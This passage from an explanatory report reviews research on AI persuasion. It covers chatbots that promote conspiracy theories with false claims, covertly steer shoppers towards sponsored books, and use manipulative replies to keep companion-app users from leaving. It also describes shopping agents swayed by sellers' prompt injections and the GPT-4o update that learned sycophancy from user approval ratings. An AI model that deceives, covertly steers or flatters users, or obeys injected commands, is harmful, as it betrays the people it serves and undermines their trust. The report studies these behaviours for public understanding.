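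The instruction also made the model less persuasive when it complied, but by a smaller amount. In comparable conversations where it did as instructed, promoting a theory moved belief 3.1 points less than debunking one (interval 0.1 to 6.1). The researchers recruited separately for this experiment, and its participants were on average about 11 years younger than those who talked with the unrestricted standard model, so comparing the two experiments is less reliable than a randomised comparison.

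A chatbot can mislead with accurate claims by listing true but suspicious-looking details and leaving out the ordinary explanation. With the standard model, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

The corrections worked well. After the model without safeguards had argued for a theory, people were told that the AI might have lied to them, and they discussed its false claims with a second chatbot. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Among people who had first talked with standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. But the correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the whole transcript, after the researchers had disclosed the deception. Someone misled by a real campaign is unlikely to get any of these conditions.

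### Does the truth have an advantage?

If the persuader is free to lie, the truth has no clear advantage in average belief. As other experiments had suggested, people rarely notice false claims during a conversation, so an invented fact can persuade them as a real one would. Lying more did not clearly make a model more persuasive. Gemini made the largest share of false claims but was the least persuasive of the three newer models in the table when promoting theories, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

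The 2024 experiments offer some evidence that truth has an advantage when the persuader is honest. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true, though nobody had required it to be accurate. About 1% of participants had named a theory that was true, such as the CIA's mind-control programme MK Ultra. The model was also supposed to argue them out of their belief, but it had no measurable effect. That group is far too small to settle the question, but the result is consistent with honest arguments working better for true conclusions.

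Debunking also produced large changes more often. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Debunking a theory and arguing for it differed most clearly in their effect on what people would say in public. In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. It rose by less than 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for the theory, and neither increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about claims that could damage their reputation. Nobody actually published a post, so the experiment measured only intentions.

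The 2024 participants were believers who started at around 80, while those in the 2026 experiments were undecided. Chatbots have therefore talked some firm believers halfway out of a theory, but no one has tested whether they can talk a firm sceptic into one. We also don't know how long a false belief from a chatbot lasts, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, corrected it straight away. The evidence that persuasion lasted two months applies only to debunking.

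### Who chooses the side

Whoever writes the system prompt decides which side most of these models argue, and the user is unlikely to notice. Participants rated the model without safeguards as about equally unbiased whichever side it took. They found it more informative and less adversarial when it promoted their theory, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. A platform that misled its users in this way might not lose their trust.

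The developer can overrule that instruction through training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested alongside the three newer models in the table, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. In most of the rest it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour. This protects users from whoever deploys the model, but it leaves the developer to decide which theories count as false. It does little to stop a determined propagandist, who could use any of the other three models.

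## Shopping with a chatbot that is paid to recommend

Whoever writes a chatbot's system prompt can decide which products it favours. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this sways people choosing a book. Two of them had also worked on the GPT-4 debate study, which measured people's opinions, but here they measured which book people picked.

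### The book experiment

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive after the study. Software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books suited people as well as the others did. If the promotion had no effect, about 20% of participants would choose a sponsored book.

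Some participants used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The rest talked with a chatbot that found five books at a time and showed the sponsored one first. In the placement condition, the chatbot described all the books neutrally. In the active persuasion condition, the researchers told the model to steer people towards the sponsored books. The disclosure condition kept this persuasion but added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In the subtle persuasion condition, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

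| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Placement in chat | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot produced an increase of only 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The researchers assigned each participant who chatted to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between the models.

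Fewer than a quarter of the people exposed to active persuasion said they had noticed any bias or steering. Even that figure probably overstates detection, because about 11% said the same when the chatbot wasn't persuading anyone. The researchers asked those who had noticed something to name the promoted books, and scored each answer by the share of the named books that were sponsored. People who had noticed nothing scored zero. The average score was 17.9% under active persuasion and 9.5% under subtle persuasion. People who became suspicious were usually right about the books, so the averages are low mainly because most people suspected nothing.

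Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The share of people who bought sponsored books was 20.5 percentage points lower with subtle persuasion than with active persuasion, though still far higher than with placement alone.

### Did disclosure help?

The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so disclosure may still help somewhat. The comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers tested active persuasion in January 2026 and disclosure in February, in a second experiment with new participants. But with disclosure, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate for placement, so disclosure clearly left most of the persuasion intact.

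Disclosure had a much larger effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, where a notice of the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved the shift in opinion. The difference may be due to what people learned from each notice. A "Sponsored" label shows readers which book someone has paid to promote, but not that the chatbot is also talking down the books without a label.

Only 39.9% of the people who were warned later reported any steering. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that disclosed promotion did not count as bias.

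### Praise for one book, caution about the rest

To see how the models persuaded, the researchers defined eleven tactics and had three language models look for them in each book description. They counted a tactic as present only if all three found it. They compared sponsored books with the other books in the same conversation.

When the models were actively persuading, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often, and made flattering claims that nobody could check from the catalogue 43 points more often. They rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false, and the difference there was 3 points. They gave the other books caveats and warnings 55 points more often and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. For example, a chatbot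 might tell a fan of Nordic crime that the sponsored thriller is exactly the kind of dark, slow-burning mystery she loves, and describe its rival as "a police procedural set in Oslo".

The caveats and flat descriptions were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. The appeals to personal taste came next. Superlatives showed no association, but they appeared in nearly every conversation, so there were few conversations without them for comparison. The models chose their own tactics, so, as in the political experiments, these associations don't establish that the tactics caused the choices.

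If the associations are causal, they help explain why the labels had so little effect, since the most effective words were about books that carried no label. They also suggest that selling a novel differs from arguing about policy. Much of the persuasion in the political experiments came from facts, whereas the models described sponsored books in slightly less analytical language than the others.

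When told to be subtle, the models mostly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions (the difference fell from 42 points to 8) and halved their appeals to personal taste. Hedging fell less, from 55 points to 38.

### What the readers lost

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each condition, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created genuine interest, because people who had only given in would have taken the money. This is a weak test, because most participants cannot have cared much about the book they chose. Roughly two thirds took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

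The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. About one in six of those who had kept their book under active persuasion now took the dollar.

The readers probably lost little, because a random sponsored book was about as likely to suit them as any other. Those the chatbot persuaded were about as confident in their choice as those it didn't. The writers of the other books probably lost the most. A chatbot steering people towards an expensive loan or a poor mattress could do its users much more harm, but they would have more reason to check its advice. Participants in this experiment spent none of their own money, shopped only once, and had to promise not to look the books up elsewhere.

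### Advertisements in ChatGPT

So far, advertising in ChatGPT looks more like placement than persuasion. OpenAI adopted it reluctantly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. On 16 January 2026, the company announced ads for American adults on its free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that conversations would stay private from advertisers, and that users would always have a way to avoid ads.

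The test began on 9 February, the same day as the second book experiment. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that in October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

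OpenAI's user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains the current rules. Labelled advertisements appear below a reply or while ChatGPT is generating an image. They come from a separate system, and the chat model has no access to them unless the user shares them. OpenAI does not accept political advertising, keeps advertisements away from conversations about health or politics, and does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages and features.

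To choose an advertisement, a model reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries for things the user might want to buy. The advertising system retrieves matching advertisements, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among the best. It can also show no advertisement. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives an example from OpenAI. A user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, and the system searches for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two.

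When personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and the advertisements they have clicked or hidden. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* adds that OpenAI can use information from advertisers, such as what someone bought after clicking. Users who switch personalisation off still get advertisements based on the current conversation. The privacy promise limits what OpenAI shares with advertisers, who see only totals such as views and clicks, but OpenAI still uses what people write to choose which advertisements they see.

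Newer advertising formats come closer to persuasion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September 2026. Someone who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that represents the business. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that these agents are labelled and kept separate from the user's original chat, and that an optional tool rewrites an advertisement's text to suit the conversation. A labelled agent that speaks for a seller somewhat resembles the disclosed persuasion in the book experiment. It differs mainly in that the user has chosen to talk to the seller and can go back to a ChatGPT that nobody has paid to favour that seller.

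Keeping ads separate from recommendations will be harder in an assistant that acts without being asked. OpenAI's assistant Dots can suggest an outing or make a purchase. In December 2026 OpenAI had no ads in Dots and did not use information from it to target ads elsewhere, but Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company left the possibility open.

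### What rivals do

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has pledged not to show advertisements and ran a Super Bowl campaign mocking OpenAI for showing them. The pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, but Anthropic still plans features that help people find and buy products. Several advertising specialists quoted in Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* expect the company to make money from advertising eventually, now that it has shareholders to satisfy.

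Google already shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. It used to exclude users who had connected their other Google apps, but it has begun testing ads with them too. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes the updated help page, which rules out ads based directly on a user's Gmail inbox but allows the use of summaries and inferences drawn from it.

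Google may also put advertisements in its separate Gemini app. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for advertisements in Gemini. Google DeepMind later posted a job for an engineering director to build them into the app, according to iProfesional's *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, which relies on reporting by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. When reporters asked about the job, Google changed the job's title but not its duties.

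### When competition protects the buyer

A platform that earns a commission has a reason to recommend the wrong product, but it risks losing users who are disappointed. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for headphones. Pair A suits them best. Pair B costs the same and is slightly worse, but its maker pays the platform $5 for each sale. If the chatbot recommends B and 400 people buy it, the platform earns $2,000.

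Suppose also that each user who stays brings the platform $50 of profit over the next few years. Recommending B then loses money if more than 40 of the 1,000 people leave because of it. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Situation | People who notice | People who leave | Profit lost | Platform's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible steering, good rivals | 200 | 100 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
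| Visible steering, rivals no better | 200 | 20 | $1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Hidden steering, good rivals | 50 | 25 | $1,250 | +$750 |

Competition makes the platform recommend A only in the first case, where users notice the steering and have a better chatbot to switch to. Few people would gain by switching if every chatbot took commissions, and a better rival would make no difference if nobody noticed the steering. If B is worth $3 less than A to each buyer, steering the 400 buyers to B costs them $1,200 in total in all three cases, but that loss affects the platform's choice only to the extent that users leave.

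The example also suggests that a platform does best by promoting products that are only a little worse than the best. A terrible pair of headphones would drive people away, but with a slightly worse pair, each buyer loses too little to notice. Buyers also rarely see how the other product would have turned out. Participants in the book experiment rated the persuasive chatbot at least as highly as the search page.

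A platform has less to gain from paid recommendations when each user is worth more to it. If each user were worth $200 instead of $50, losing only 10 of them would cancel the commission. This may be one reason why OpenAI shows advertisements to people who pay little or nothing but not to subscribers on its more expensive plans, although those subscribers are also paying to avoid advertisements.

The risk of being exposed by outsiders can restrain a platform even when its users notice nothing. If a newspaper revealed the hidden steering in the third case and 300 of the 1,000 people left, the platform would lose $15,000. A 5% chance of exposure would therefore cancel the $750 gain. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of system prompts and model behavior, which would raise that chance. They also suggest requiring platforms to separate recommendations from commercial aims. OpenAI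 has promised that kind of separation in ChatGPT, but users cannot check it from their conversations.

Keeping advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers also leaves some of the conflict of interest in place. Most campaigns in ChatGPT now bid for clicks or for results such as purchases, so OpenAI earns more when a conversation leads people to click or buy. An answer recommending that someone repair their old headphones would leave less to advertise. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has tuned ChatGPT's answers to increase clicks or purchases, and it has promised to put users' trust before revenue.

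### The case for targeted advertising

An advertisement can also tell people about something they would want but have never heard of. OpenAI makes this case for small businesses in particular, and an auction can work in their favour. For example, a hiker with wide feet might ask ChatGPT about blisters. If 10% of the people who click on a small firm's advertisement for wide boots buy a pair, and the firm makes $30 on each, it can afford up to $3 a click. A famous brand whose boots fit few of these people might sell to 2% and make $50 a pair, so it can afford only $1. The small firm wins the auction, and the hiker gets boots that fit.

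However, the result depends on profit as well as fit. If the famous brand made $200 a pair, it could pay up to $4 a click and outbid the firm with the better boots. OpenAI reduces this problem by ranking advertisements on relevance as well as bids. Advertisements are less useful when ChatGPT already has information about the wide boots, since it could recommend them without anyone paying. They therefore help most with new or obscure products. They also fund a free service that many people could not otherwise afford.

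The book experiment promoted books at random, and Salvi and colleagues point out that an advertiser who matched books to readers could persuade even more of them. Some of the extra buyers would be glad to have found the book, and the chatbot would simply have talked others into buying it, but sales figures would not show how many buyers were in each group.

OpenAI's published results do not show whether buyers benefit from advertisements in ChatGPT either. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of users' trust and that users dismissed few of them. It has also described an online retailer that earned three times what it spent on advertisements. These results show that users tolerate the advertisements and that an advertiser profited. To measure the effect on buyers, OpenAI could show advertisements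 to a random half of its users and compare what each half bought, what it paid and how much it returned.

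## AI agents that buy and bargain for people

Shoppers can also use AI agents, which are language models that can act as well as talk, for example by opening a browser, filling in a form and paying. If sellers use AI to persuade, a buyer's agent might read the sales pitch, compare the offers and bargain for the buyer.

### What Dots and Muse can do

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it books travel, negotiates, gets bills lowered and keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, which work inside ChatGPT and can browse, send emails and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Dots first cost $100 a month. In December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Muse is free up to a usage limit, with paid plans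 at $20 and $100, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

Users decide which accounts to connect, but the companies choose the defaults. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as purchases. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a separate program called Sentinel checks what Muse tries to do and can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Engadget found that Muse's default setting asked permission for only some actions, and that Meta used people's interactions to improve its models unless they opted out. OpenAI also decides which model does the work, and Forlini reports that it now routes some of the Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power than its best one.

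### How a stronger agent moves the price

Suppose someone is selling a used bicycle. The lowest price they would accept, called the reserve price, is $60, and the most the buyer would pay is $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have a surplus of $40 to divide. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The prices below are invented.

| Agents | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
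|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| Seller's agent stronger | $90 | $30 | $10 |
| Buyer's agent stronger | $70 | $10 | $30 |
| Seller's agent holds out for $105 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

When the price rises from $80 to $90, the buyer pays 12.5% more but loses half the gain. A small change in price can therefore greatly change how the two sides share the surplus. The buyer's agent could do even better by finding a second seller who would accept $65. The first seller would then have to lower its price to about $65, and the buyer would gain $35.

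In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model matters when AI agents bargain. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. The seller's agent was given the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent was given a budget, and they bargained for up to 30 rounds. Nine models each played both roles.

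When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained with itself, buyers got an average discount of 6.1% from the retail price. The discount fell to 3.0% when the much older GPT-3.5 took over as the buyer, and rose to 17.4% when GPT-3.5 was the seller instead. Across the three weak models in this comparison, a weak buyer paid 1% to 2% more than a strong one, and a weak seller received 7% to 14% less.

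These last figures understate what the weaker side lost, because they are percentages of the price rather than of its gain from the deal. If the bicycle's seller received 14% less than $80, their gain would fall from $20 to about $9. The average payment in this comparison was around $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties must have dominated it, and the discounts are a better guide for ordinary shopping.

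### Who gets the surplus

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's in these negotiations, but later experiments disagree about which side has the advantage. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that nearly every model captured more of the surplus as a seller than as a buyer. This may be partly because models were more willing to walk away when selling. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, reached agreement in 99.8% of feasible cases as a buyer and 96.5% as a seller. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, the result depended on the model's developer. Buyers took 52.7% to 91.4% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models and 44.3% to 53.9% with Google's Gemini models. A company that chose its agent only for general ability could end up with one that tends to favour the other side.

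Agents in a strong bargaining position also gained less than economic theory predicts. In theory, the more patient side gets most of the surplus. When sellers in the supply-chain study were far more patient, buyers got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When buyers were more patient, they got 70.9%, although the theory predicted about 91%.

Having more information even backfired in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026). When only one side's agent was fully informed, the other side captured more of the surplus. With Claude Opus 4.7 and a better-informed seller, the buyer's share exceeded the seller's by 41% of the surplus. This may be because an agent that knows the other side's limit proposes an even split, while one that doesn't know it keeps pushing for a better price, but that is only a guess.

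Both results favor people with little bargaining power. They may not last, since a firm with patience or inside knowledge has a strong incentive to instruct or train its agent to use those advantages.

### A market with real goods

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of its employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend and bargained on the company's chat system without consulting the employee again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, and the employees handed over the goods.

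The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals it did not carry out. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

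People were randomly assigned a model, but the deals that went through were not random. If Opus was better at finding promising deals, the price differences overstate its skill at bargaining. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference estimated for the same item, probably because the two averages cover different goods.

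If a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the two estimated effects would nearly cancel out, and the price would change by only about 23 cents. As far as prices go, people would mostly be paying for a better agent to keep up with other people's agents.

Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, and 28 people are too few to reveal a modest preference. But participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas a real customer would see only one.

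Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. But Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which prompting strategies did affect how well agents performed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people repeatedly refined their agents' prompts over about 120,000 negotiations. They concluded that the established principles of human negotiation still apply to AI agents but don't fully explain how the agents behave. Anthropic's participants, by contrast, gave their instructions in a single interview of less than ten minutes and couldn't revise them.

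### The case for a balance of power

A large retailer has sales staff, customer data and the means to test thousands of prices, while its customer may have only ten minutes to shop after work. An AI agent could reduce this imbalance because it costs little to run. It can read the contract, ask 20 sellers for a quote and turn down a pushy one without the embarrassment a person might feel. It also receives the sales talk instead of the customer, whose loneliness or impatience a seller might exploit.

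*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this argument in a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, messaged the businesses' agents and paid. A purchase had value to the customer only if it included every item and feature they wanted, and their gain was that value minus the price. Leading models of 2025 did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items without knowing its features. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

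The agents did worse with longer lists of businesses, even though they don't tire and should be good at comparing many businesses. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

Agents may also trade when they shouldn't. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which expert sellers know more than their customers, as mechanics do. Customers' agents traded more than people had in an earlier experiment with the same rules, and they concentrated their trade on fewer sellers. In some versions, they kept trading even though they earned less than they would have by not trading.

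### Who gets a good agent

Agents can restore the balance only if ordinary people have agents about as good as those of the companies they deal with. AI prices have fallen quickly, and a free agent may well be better than none, though neither Zhu's team nor Anthropic tested this, because they gave both sides an agent. But a company selling to millions of people can afford the best model for every negotiation, while OpenAI is looking for cheaper ways to run a $20 service. A weaker agent also loses its user more money on larger purchases. Paying 2% too much costs 40 cents on a $20 lamp and $600 on a $30,000 car.

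Sellers can also refuse to deal with an agent. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that Amazon blocked Muse within weeks of its release. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and may put customers' information at risk, which Meta disputes. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it offers shopping agents of its own, including one that buys from other companies' sites, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon says, though, that that agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

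The question is unsettled in American law. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that would have kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) explains that the court regarded the agent as a tool and the customer as the one visiting Amazon, partly because the agent worked through the customer's device. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so the same reasoning may not apply to it. Retailers can still block agents by technical means or sue over breaches of their terms of service.

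### Whose side the agent is on

We can learn little about loyalty from the experiments, because the researchers told every agent to serve its own side. Bansal and colleagues point out that customers in their market lost money because their agents made mistakes, not because the agents had conflicting interests. Outside the laboratory, a personal agent belongs to a company that may also earn money from sellers. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, says that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems. It also says that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*.

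If a company let sellers pay to have its agent favour their products, users would struggle to detect it. Most readers in the book experiment didn't notice the chatbot steering them, even though they saw the books it was describing unfavourably. An agent that shops alone might show the user only its final choice. The company that trains the model can also influence how hard it bargains, and Anthropic's participants could not tell a good bargainer from a poor one.

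An agent can also serve its user badly when it has no conflict of interest. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, buyers' agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest one. Their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of agents with small budgets. Part of that gap exists because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount. Even so, it seems unwise to let an agent treat the user's entire bank balance as its budget.

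### Whether sellers can sway the agent

Sellers will try to persuade agents as they now persuade people. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses put invented awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in text the model reads, such as an order to always choose their restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. GPT-4.1 also resisted them well, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash except against the most aggressive injections. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to sway, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. People with cheap agents may therefore be easier to cheat as well as worse at bargaining.

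When search results listed three identical businesses, their order had little effect on which one leading models chose. But a small Qwen model chose the third business in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches, where chance would give 33%.

Speed was a much bigger advantage. Every model chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and third offers almost never won. An agent like this would buy the bicycle for $80 without hearing from the seller who would have taken $65. It would also reward businesses for answering quickly instead of charging less.

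In Zhu's negotiations, sellers' agents often simply asked for the buyer's budget. Many buyers' agents revealed it despite instructions not to, and some then paid more than the retail price. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, expect sellers to use AI to tune product listings to the agents that read them. The researchers built a mock online shop that varies its listings at random to test what causes an agent to choose a product, and found that models differ in how they choose. A seller could use the same method to find out what works on each popular agent.

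The user's approval is the last safeguard before a purchase. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex, which is why Muse requests approval only for the more sensitive ones. Even a careful user can judge only what the agent reports. Muse keeps a full record of its actions, but it can't include prices from sellers Muse never contacted.

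## Companion chatbots and flattery

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and some people talk with one every day. The companies that run these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and in-app purchases, so they usually gain when people stay longer. General assistants can play the same role. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of that third had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

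### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* focuses on the moment a user tries to leave. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot, since they could just close the app. In three collections of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. A company can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

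The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people sorted the replies. The chatbots responded with emotional manipulation 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The chatbot on the sixth app, Flourish, never did. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter.

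These rates don't show that the companies designed the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked with randomly chosen popular characters, and a model playing a possessive boyfriend will probably object when the user leaves. Still, the companies decide what their characters may do, and Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without using such tactics.

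Two experiments measured how well the tactics work and what drawbacks they have. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of the replies below. In the second, 1,137 people read one exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, whether they would stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
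|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

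In another 3% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

Replies that appealed to fear of missing out kept people in the conversation about six times as long as a plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, can only refer to the number of messages. People stayed out of curiosity, not because they enjoyed the conversation more. The other tactics often made people angry, so they wrote more messages. Guilt explained none of the effect, although the neglect replies seem designed to produce it. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than 40% were polite.

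The cruder tactics, restraint and neglect, made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Appeals to fear of missing out did not measurably increase any of these reactions. Competition may therefore discourage companies from making chatbots that beg or threaten, but it gives them little reason to give up appeals to fear of missing out, which keep people longest.

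The experiment probably overstates how well these tactics override a decision to leave, because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to go on. Even the strongest tactic added less than a minute and a half, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on any bond with the chatbot. People who hear "one more thing" every night may also learn to ignore it.

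### How approval trained GPT-4o to flatter

A model can also learn to please its users without anyone intending it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

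OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring replies with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The company decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user writes that he plans to quit his job tomorrow to sell candles. A chatbot could respond frankly by asking about his savings or flatter him by praising his courage. The scores below are invented.

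| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 8 | 5 |
| User approval | 5 | 9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

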